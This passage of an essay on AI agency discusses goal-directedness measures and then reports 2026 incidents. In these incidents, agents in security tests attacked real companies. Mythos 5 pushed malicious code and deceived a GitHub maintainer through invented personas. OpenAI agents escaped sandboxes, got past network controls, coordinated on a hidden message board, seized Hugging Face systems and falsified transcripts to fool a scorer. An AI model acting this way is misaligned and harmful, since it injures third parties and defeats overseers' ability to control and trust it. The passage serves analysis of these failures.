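1. The best prediction based on the goal has exactly these probabilities. Its average logarithm is 0.9 × log(0.9) + 0.1 × log(1/30), or about −0.43.
2. Blind guessing gives each site a probability of one quarter, and log(1/4) is about −1.39.
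3. The difference is about 0.95 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

An assistant that always opened the right site would score 1.39, the maximum for one choice among four options, and one that chose at random would score 0. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that can go left or right heads for the cheese 80% of the time. It scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, so even a fairly reliable mouse provides little evidence of a goal when it has only two options.

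They also tried the measure on a simulated grid where a program had to reach a target zone without falling off a cliff. When the target was one square, the best possible policy scored 37.8 for that goal. When they made the zone much larger, the best policy's score fell to 18.9, because more ways of moving lead to a large zone, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program aimed for it. Similarly, if an AI agent ends up on a page that almost any search would have found, that is weak evidence that it was pursuing the page, whereas a long series of steps useful only for reaching one particular server is much stronger evidence that it was pursuing that server.

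Nobody can calculate such a score from an incident report, because the method requires running different policies in the same environment, and the computation may be impractical in a complicated one. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher chooses to measure. A system that always responds in the same way to the same input can look perfectly goal-directed toward its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues think we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it produces.

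The measure also fails to distinguish an agent from a script, because the January script gets the highest possible score for finding the population table as long as the table stays at its old address. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes a system only under the conditions in which it is measured, and suggest that deliberate changes like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones. Moving the table and then scoring the script and the assistant again would do this.

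### Measurements on language models

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of whether models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI use the abilities they have when a larger task calls for several of them. A success rate alone would confuse goal-directedness with skill, because a model may pursue a goal it lacks the ability to reach. Suppose the assistant can find a table and can check its totals when asked to do either. If it skips the check during a longer job that needs one, lack of ability doesn't explain the omission.

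Most of the models were not fully goal-directed in this sense. This is evidence against the view that they do everything they can to reach their goals, but it doesn't show that they lack agency, since people also leave abilities unused. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may score differently.

A low score isn't necessarily a fault. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* points out that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness, because the end doesn't justify all means. An agent that can get past a login page but stops at it would score lower on this kind of measure for leaving that ability unused.

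### Whether the accounts admit too much

A common objection to all these accounts is that they count too many things as agents. Chai and Railton find a minimal dimension of agency even in a motion-sensitive light switch, though they add that we don't credit it with much. A thermostat that always switches its heater correctly scores the full 0.69 nats for each reading, so after two readings it matches the most that the assistant could score for choosing among four websites. If a thermostat qualifies so easily, calling an AI system an agent might seem uninformative.

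A defender can reply that a theory may recognise simple agents and still distinguish them from complicated ones. For the dispute about the 2026 incidents, an account has to distinguish an AI agent from a worm. MEG doesn't do this reliably, since a worm that always spreads successfully could score very well. The seven capacities do better, because a typical worm has almost no ability to plan or to learn from unexpected results. The adaptation test separates the two most clearly, provided that adaptation within a run counts, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks agency also requires consciousness.

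### Whether language agents are stable enough

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, raise the opposite worry, arguing that language agents struggle to meet any standard of agency because they may lack the stable identity that every standard presupposes. To have such an identity, an agent must be distinguishable from its environment, recognisable as the same agent across moments and sessions, and reasonably consistent in its descriptions and actions.

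They trace the difficulty to the language model. It keeps no record of earlier exchanges unless someone includes them in its input. It generates words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Small changes in wording can also change the output a great deal. The model receives information about the world only as text, which may omit or distort something important.

The harness makes up for some of this by feeding the earlier text back to the model at every turn. Perrier and Bennett accept that this improves consistency, but object that earlier decisions may disappear if someone shortens or rearranges the text. That is a serious problem for an assistant that must keep a promise for months, but it matters less for a single act. A person with severe amnesia who makes a cup of tea is still acting, even if she won't remember it tomorrow. Similarly, an AI agent may need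 only enough continuity to get from choosing a target to reaching it.

Randomness doesn't settle whether a system has agency either. The assistant that opens the right site 90% of the time varies between runs, but we can still predict most of what it does from its goal. Similarly, a commuter who varies his route is still trying to get to work.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss. If rephrasing a request without changing its meaning regularly led an agent to pursue something else, it would be doubtful that the goal in the request had explained its earlier behaviour, and predictions based on that goal would often fail. Knowing that a system contains a language model isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and the rate may well differ between models and harnesses. Perrier and Bennett themselves call for measuring the stability of agents before, during and after deployment.

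### Which system is the agent

Perrier and Bennett also ask how to distinguish an agent from the model it runs on, the user's prompt and the environment its text describes. Several agents can run on one model at once, so someone who says "the agent did it" might mean the model, one run, or the whole system of models, software and people.

A model on its own is a poor candidate for an agent because it does nothing without a harness. A run of the model in its harness is a better candidate, because it combines a goal, observations and the results of earlier actions, and the assistant changes course after an error during the run. One can also draw the boundary to include training, as Kenton and colleagues draw it around the thermostat and its designers. The company that trains a model adapts, since it can retrain a model that behaves badly.

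Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer depends on how detailed the description of a system is. They analyse a learning program with two parts, an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates how good each action would be. The parts are two agents with different goals in a detailed description, but the program is a single agent in a coarser one. They regard both descriptions as accurate.

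Their procedure works less well when a human and a robot share a goal, because it assigns all the decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error, which arises because the example breaks one of the procedure's assumptions. The error matters for the dispute between the extension reading and the agency reading because, while an assistant and its user pursue exactly the same outcome, the procedure can't distinguish two agents from one agent with a tool.

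The run is the most useful unit for studying an incident, because its records contain the obstacles and the responses to them. Choosing it doesn't rule out agency at a larger scale. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. A company, for example, acts through its employees, who are also acting. By the same reasoning, an AI agent may still have acted even if a developer acted through it.

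### Permission and the measures

None of these accounts makes permission a condition of agency. The woman opens the umbrella intentionally whether or not it belongs to her. If the statistics office banned AI agents from its website, an assistant that opened the site anyway 90% of the time would still score 0.95. An assistant whose usual route stops working adapts whether it asks the user for help, consults another public source or breaks in.

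Chai and Railton come closest to including permission. They mention "self-regulation in light of norms" as a capacity of more sophisticated agents, though they leave it out of their seven. But being able to follow rules is different from having permission. An embezzler who follows office rules to avoid suspicion has that ability, but he doesn't have permission to take the money.

Researchers could also treat obedience as the goal and use MEG to study whether a rule affects an agent's behaviour. Suppose a rule allows two of the four websites and the agent always opens one of those two, chosen at random. It scores 0.69 nats for obedience, the maximum for this goal. An agent that always opens one of the two forbidden sites gets the same score, because MEG counts consistently avoiding an outcome the same as consistently pursuing it.

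## Cases in which the agents already had internet access

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had to break out of a closed network before they could reach other people's computers. In several other incidents disclosed in 2026, the people running the agents had already connected them to the internet, some by mistake and some on purpose. These agents did not have to escape, so the dispute is about how they interpreted the systems they reached, and whether that affected what they did.

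### Tests that were online by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records for tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs and describes three incidents, which occurred in six of those runs. In August, Anthropic discovered runs that its search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. In a longer assessment published in September, it reported that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training records, and found nothing else as severe.

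All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a practice machine and find a piece of secret text, the flag. The models ran without the filters used in Anthropic's products, though they kept their safety training. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and did not limit where they could look for the flag. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

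Anthropic left internet access open to the agents. One model reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, but players of such games normally use whatever credentials they find. The agents then seized most of the access they gained to other owners' computers. Their assigned task was to break into a computer, and they broke into the wrong ones.

Other developers have reported similar cases. In another of Irregular's tests, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model from OpenAI broke into the real site. OpenAI (2026) says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also cites a Meta statement about a misconfigured outside test of its model Muse Spark 1.1, and a report that Google said one of its models had gained unauthorised access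 to three outside systems. A shared testing firm can explain why the connection was open in both the Anthropic and the OpenAI cases, but not what the models did with it.

### Opus 4.7: a real company taken for part of the game

In a hacking exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a made-up company's chat application. In four runs it failed, found a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that company instead. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of the real company's users, read their data and deleted an account.

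The model had correctly identified the company as real, and its chain of thought described the people in the database as real users. Anthropic's researchers paused the recorded run at many points and questioned the model. It answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether this was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation to access the system. Its main explanation was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers. But when the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it had none.

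They also edited the record and had the model continue from there many times. With the record unedited, the model acted against the company in about 69% of samples. Adding a record that showed the business was years old barely changed the rate (67%). Adding a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those samples the model only read things and changed nothing. A firm note from the operator that access was prohibited cut the rate to zero.

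These results suggest that the model's conduct depended on whether it believed it had permission. It treated being able to reach the company as evidence that the company was a permitted target. The model rarely examined this inference, which was weak because the prompt had ruled out any internet connection. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the run, the question of ownership or authorisation came up in the model's reasoning in only 1.5% of samples.

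### Mythos 5: a belief that evidence barely moved

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, had the task of breaking into a different made-up company. It published malicious code on PyPI, the public registry most people use to install Python software. PyPI removed the code within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that examine new software. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database.

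Anyone can open an account on PyPI and publish there, but the model used the registry for something it isn't meant for. It also accessed the database without authorization, using credentials the firm had issued to its own scanner.

Early in the run, the model reasoned that on the real internet its plan would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", as Anthropic quotes it. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When the security firms' scanners began to run its code, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

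In July Anthropic largely accepted this account. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and thought the models' belief in a simulation "arguably" reasonable. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed. Several tests had led to the change:

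- The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.
- They paused the run and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the code, it almost never did.
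- They described some of these questions as private notes that no operator would read. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.
- They added evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to the plan. It then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of samples, up from 11%, but went on acting outside its sandbox about as often as before, in roughly 45%.

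The last test bears most directly on agency, because the standard conception requires a belief to help cause the action it explains. The model's statements about the simulation changed a great deal while its conduct hardly changed, so those statements do little to explain the conduct, and its pursuit of the flag explains more. In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to 2% or less instead of stopping.

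Evidence could still stop the model if it was explicit enough. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the code by its original route, though in 22% of samples it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope worked 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the model's input, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

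That drop fits Perrier and Bennett's worry about the stability of language agents, since a few turns of the model's own activity were often enough to override an instruction. The model kept pursuing its goal of finding the flag through more than 1,800 actions, even as the limits on how it could do so lost their effect.

Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal state and found weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. For example, in 19% of the actions where its reasoning described the environment as simulated, one tool produced descriptions of a real environment. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic doesn't treat the result as decisive.

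### Two models that tried to stop

The third incident involved a research model that Anthropic uses internally. The practice target shut down partway through the exercise because it was set to run for only 24 hours. The model searched for the target and ended up on the public internet. It used about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. It then mistook some neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope, and left it alone.

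Anthropic at first found this encouraging because its newest model had stopped without being told to, but replays made the outcome look more like luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of samples. It never did so when the researchers replaced the target company's name with a fictitious one, and always did so when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. The model's beliefs about the target therefore affected its behavior, but it seldom reached the right conclusion unaided.

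The researchers also added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every sample with this instruction, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. This was bad judgement in using the access it had been granted, but it harmed nothing outside the exercise. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and issued a command to abort, which failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times.

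Between those attempts, the agent kept searching and found a stranger's machine. It took control of it with a password it found there, collected more credentials, and read one person's private information. It never described its surroundings as a simulation. It regarded the machines as part of the exercise, and in only about 1% of its reasoning passages did it consider that they might belong to someone outside the exercise.

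People had given the model an unfinished task and accidentally left it no way to exit, so this incident fits the extension reading best. But the broken command didn't direct the model to anyone else's computer. The model could have used up its remaining budget on harmless turns. On the extension reading, it must have failed to do so because of persistence it acquired in training.

### The British tests, where the connection was deliberate

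The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at two practice networks in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

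In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that volunteers maintain on GitHub. It researched the maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. According to a summary of its reasoning quoted by Willison (2026), it planned to delay a supportive comment from one of the invented people so that the comment would look independent. The maintainer rejected the code.

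AISI had given the agent internet access, so using it to target strangers was off-purpose use. GitHub lets the public open accounts and propose changes to projects, but the company confirmed that some of the agent's activity broke its terms of service. The agent also got around some of GitHub's network restrictions, which was seized access. It tried to take over the maintainer's machine, or his coding assistant's, which would also have been seized access if it had succeeded.

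GPT-5.6 Sol did less. It used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly visible. This counts as seized access for the same reason that logging in with a published key does. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, but the setup didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that anyone's system contacted it.

### What the instructions ruled out

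AISI's instructions named the practice networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. According to OpenAI, the instructions did not specify how the agents could use the internet. The 19 actions therefore went against the instructions to different degrees.

The open-source project was not on the list of permitted targets, so attacking it was outside the stated scope. The instructions did not mention other actions, such as opening accounts, writing to people and lying to them. AISI explains that it had not thought instructions about these necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend.

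AISI's silence about deception could not have authorised it, because only the maintainer could agree to changes in his project. But the silence does matter for judging the agent, because someone who lies to finish a job when nobody has mentioned lying has shown poor judgement or bad values but hasn't defied an order.

Some of the prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the instructions to solve the task as intended, so a seemingly impossible task wasn't necessary for this behavior.

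Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising because AISI had combined internet access with disabled filters. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Internet access and disabled filters made the attacks possible, but all seven models ran under those conditions, so the difference in their behavior must be partly due to the models themselves.

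### Whether the agent knew the maintainer was real

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Yet it appears to have regarded the developers as characters in the exercise.

The harness may have helped preserve that mistake. When a run grows too long for the model to take in, the model writes a summary and continues from that. In this run, the summary described the maintainers as "personas", so later turns started from text that already presented real people as invented.

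Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested how much the mistake mattered. They replaced "personas" with "people" and added up to 16 further corrections, such as a note that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. They then resumed the run with a simulated internet, and separately asked the model about the maintainer. With about four corrections, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack or its preparations in every sample. It usually stopped only when the summary also contained a section saying not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

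When Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model whether the maintainer was real, it often defended the wrong answer with bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive is probably to complete the task.

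The evidence is limited because it comes largely from what the model wrote about itself and because the resumed runs really were simulated, though Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of them that its tool results might be fake. The gap between what models said and what they did also depends on the question. Most of the other models tested sometimes attacked in situations where they said a real person would be harmed. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

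### An ordinary research task

Unlike all these agents, the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website in June 2026 had no instructions to attack anything. Its developers had given it web access, and it ran into blocks while researching public healthcare spending.

Whether the agent seized access depends on whether the site's owner put the blocks there to keep visitors out, as with the invented records page that rejects a request. Either way, the agent's developers had not told it to behave like a hacker, so such an instruction cannot explain its persistence. Anthropic expects the misconduct of its own models to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Australian case is a reason to be cautious about that expectation, although it involved another company's model.

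### Which cases fit the extension reading

The table compares the incidents that arose during tests.

| Case | Network access | Third-party access | Stated scope | What the agent took the target to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Left open | Seized | Find the flag; no limits on where to look | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Left open | Off-purpose use of PyPI; seized from a security firm | Same | A simulation, by its own account |
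| Internal research model | Left open | Seized | Same | Another contestant's target, then a real company |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Left open | Seized | Same | A machine belonging to the exercise |
| OpenAI's model, Irregular's test | Left open | Seized | Find hidden information in a simulated environment | Part of the simulation, according to OpenAI |
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | Granted, used off-purpose | Off-purpose use of GitHub, partly seized; attempted seizure from the maintainer | Named practice networks; internet use not covered | A character in the exercise, on a website that was probably real |
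| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's test | Granted, used off-purpose | Seized, with another agent's token | Same as for Mythos 5 | A possible way into the practice network |

An action based on a mistaken belief is still an action. A woman who opens her umbrella because she wrongly thinks it is raining still opens it intentionally. So even if every agent in the table had sincerely believed that its target was permitted, that would affect how much to blame it, not whether it acted.

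The view that agents only extend what their developers set up is well supported as an account of where the goals came from. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents of any goal beyond the assigned task, and AISI says its agents were also acting to complete their assigned task. There is also some evidence that the agents' dispositions came from training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which may lead its models to assume they are in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the ground that nothing was real, and those episodes were in fact simulated.

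Mythos 5's final training had also left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic now considers this omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But the company found no single root cause, and the milder biased reasoning it saw during training did not become more common as training went on.

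The attack on the open-source project is the hardest case to explain under the extension reading. AISI supplied the goal and the connection, but nobody suggested targeting the project, inventing reviewers or making false denials. When one method met resistance, the agent tried another, which is the kind of adjustment the adaptation test is meant to detect. Supporters of the extension reading can't attribute these steps to the instructions or the open network, since most runs had both and produced nothing similar. The remaining explanation is the dispositions Mythos 5 acquired in training, and its developers neither intended nor foresaw that these would produce this conduct.

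## The case in which agents opened a closed network: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face during tests that were supposed to run on a closed network. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and they had to defeat several controls to reach it. The day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) called it "a multistep plot of its own creation", meant to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it "the first autonomous agent cyber attack", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

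Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports another question people had about the AI: "How did it rationalize its behavior?" Two reports published on 26 August answer much of this question. OpenAI wrote one. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote the other. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it.

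### What OpenAI had set up

The agents in the July attack were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a flag. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

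Some of the tasks can't be completed by the method the instructions allow, though nobody intended this. The test's makers couldn't always tell whether a weakness was exploitable, and Wijk and colleagues cite the makers' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs aren't exploitable. OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. The two figures may measure different things, since an agent can sometimes get the right flag by a forbidden route.

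OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package store that ran on a product called Artifactory. Until July, many agents used the same credential for it. In some other training and research runs, agents could also read web pages through a filtered service.

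About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with more safeguards.

### May and June: notes in the package store

The first signs appeared during training. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to seize internet access through the package store, but failed.

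On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Over the following days, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The agents exploited no vulnerability, but they used a credential that OpenAI had issued to them for fetching software, so the board was off-purpose use, like the messages that the invented agents left in a shared results folder.

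On 13 May, an agent looking for the same protein file guessed that its exercise might have come from Hugging Face, and searched there with a user's token that was already exposed on the internet. OpenAI had allowed the agent to read the web through the filtered service, but nobody had given it the token, so it took its access to Hugging Face without permission. On 26 May, other agents found six such tokens and used them to write to the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

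By then, agents in closed sandboxes had also reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the package store, partly with information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw both an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. A month later, agents were still using the board.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym seized administrator rights over the package store. A monitoring alert the next day led staff to the evaluation. They found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

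The agents carried on until their traffic brought the store down late on 4 July. Staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator control. The staff took the store offline, replaced it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaws they had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered.

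Leaving an evaluation running doesn't mean permitting everything the agents do in it. The on-call staff were judging whether an alert was serious enough to stop a test, and they had no authority to consent for Hugging Face. Neither report suggests that the agents knew of the decision, so it probably didn't encourage them. But more than six weeks before the break-in, some people at OpenAI had seen agents leaving notes for one another, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

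### July: out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. By the next day, some had reached the internet again and others were leaving notes in the rebuilt store. The permissions they needed to install software also let them write to the store, even without the old credential. Nobody seems to have intended the agents to write there, so the July board is better described as the use of access that had been left open.

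The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On 9 July, two agents independently seized control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. The second then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The refusal gave the agent good evidence that OpenAI did not want it online, but it found a way past the controls and seized internet access as well.

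The agents also took access to bystanders' accounts and computing resources. They stored files in a stranger's account on another company's platform, using a password or key that was already public. They broke into a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. The application in that sandbox required no login, so access to it was already open, but the agents then seized control of it.

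No person had suggested Hugging Face as a target. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there that it thought might be useful, and asked whether anyone on the board had credentials. The next day another agent, 38148c, found some and posted them. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, all of which belonged to Hugging Face users and were already exposed online.

At first some agents asked dataset owners for access, and a few received it. They presumably asked from other people's accounts, because OpenAI has not seen any agent succeed in opening its own account. If so, the owners had agreed to give access to the account holders.

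On 11 July, 38148c found a flaw that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential data, including credentials for the company's own systems. That afternoon, another agent started running commands on the company's production systems, which serve real users. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run their own code on 41 of the units that process datasets for the site and downloaded four private code repositories, all without Hugging Face's permission.

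Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why, but suspect that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its data was affected. It discovered its agents' role on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure led investigators to the stolen Hugging Face credentials.

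### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They also had a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. The transcripts are therefore probably missing little activity, at least by agents that used this board.

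Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too long for three people to read. AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although other agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the agents doing the analysis made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no outright lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out.

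OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It could redact any non-public information, though the investigators state that, apart from redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrase much of what they report. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July. The account of what happened in May, and of what staff noticed, therefore comes from OpenAI's own report.

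Wijk and colleagues also had no access to the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They could only read what the agents wrote before acting. That is weaker evidence of what caused the actions than Anthropic could get for Mythos 5 by changing one fact in a record of its run and checking whether the model still attacked.

### Who joined the attack, and why

About 1,200 agents used the main board during the period the investigators studied, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

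That proportion doesn't show how often the model would attack an outside company in general. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and those that did had usually received an impossible task. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. The 700 participants' decisions also weren't independent, since nearly all were copies of one model and were reading one another's messages.

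To study motives, the investigators had AI analysts tag the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour of recruitment on 11 July. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To see the program that scored the test, or learn about it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain infrastructure or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
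| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work, or as part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To get the program they were supposed to attack restarted | 25 |
| To help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

The analysts judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues therefore think the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, much as early press reports had, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

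The two accounts overlap, since most agents gave both reasons and some may have been looking for other agents' records to learn about the scorer. The investigators also hadn't had time to check the tags carefully. In both accounts, most agents were trying to pass a test OpenAI had given them.

But trying to raise their own scores doesn't explain everything the agents did. Many shared discoveries that were no use for their own task. One agent, which became a coordinator of the attack, hoped to find the logs of earlier agents that had worked on its task. It reasoned that the logs might contain new ideas even if all those agents had failed, and that it had a large budget and "can help broader ecosystem". Others passed on their notes before their runs ended. The agents also developed rules for working together, such as naming an owner for each shared resource and letting others veto a plan. By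 13 July, at least 19 had posted cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a message.

Some of this behavior resembles following orders. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator, and the investigators note that agents may have treated such messages as instructions. If so, they were a little like Hardy's confused compiler, which used its authority to do what someone else asked. But the messages came from other agents in the same tests, so no outsider had chosen the target.

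### A scoring check that did not exist

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but most of the work on the board over the next day and a half went into finding ways to make the flags look as if they had come from the permitted method.

The agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. Their instructions, which warned that other approaches would fail, gave them another reason to believe this. But as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never set up a scorer that checked the transcripts. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how to get around the scorer they expected.

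The belief also made some agents value their own runs less. Agents that had already seen a flag by the forbidden route called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would disqualify them. Some then volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs but might teach the others something. One still had a very large budget and hesitated until other agents urged it to go ahead. It decided that its prospects might already be close to zero and wrote, "Sacrifice rational", but it could probably have passed by submitting the flag it had.

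This is better evidence about whether beliefs guided these agents than Mythos 5's talk of a simulation. The real scoring rule gave them no reason to attack Hugging Face, but the rule they believed in explains why they looked there for information about the scorer. The belief gained them nothing, as the investigators saw no agent find a general way to beat the imagined check before 13 July, and many agents stopped before they could submit an answer.

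Some agents also tried to hide how they had obtained their results, mainly from the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

### Limits the agents recognised

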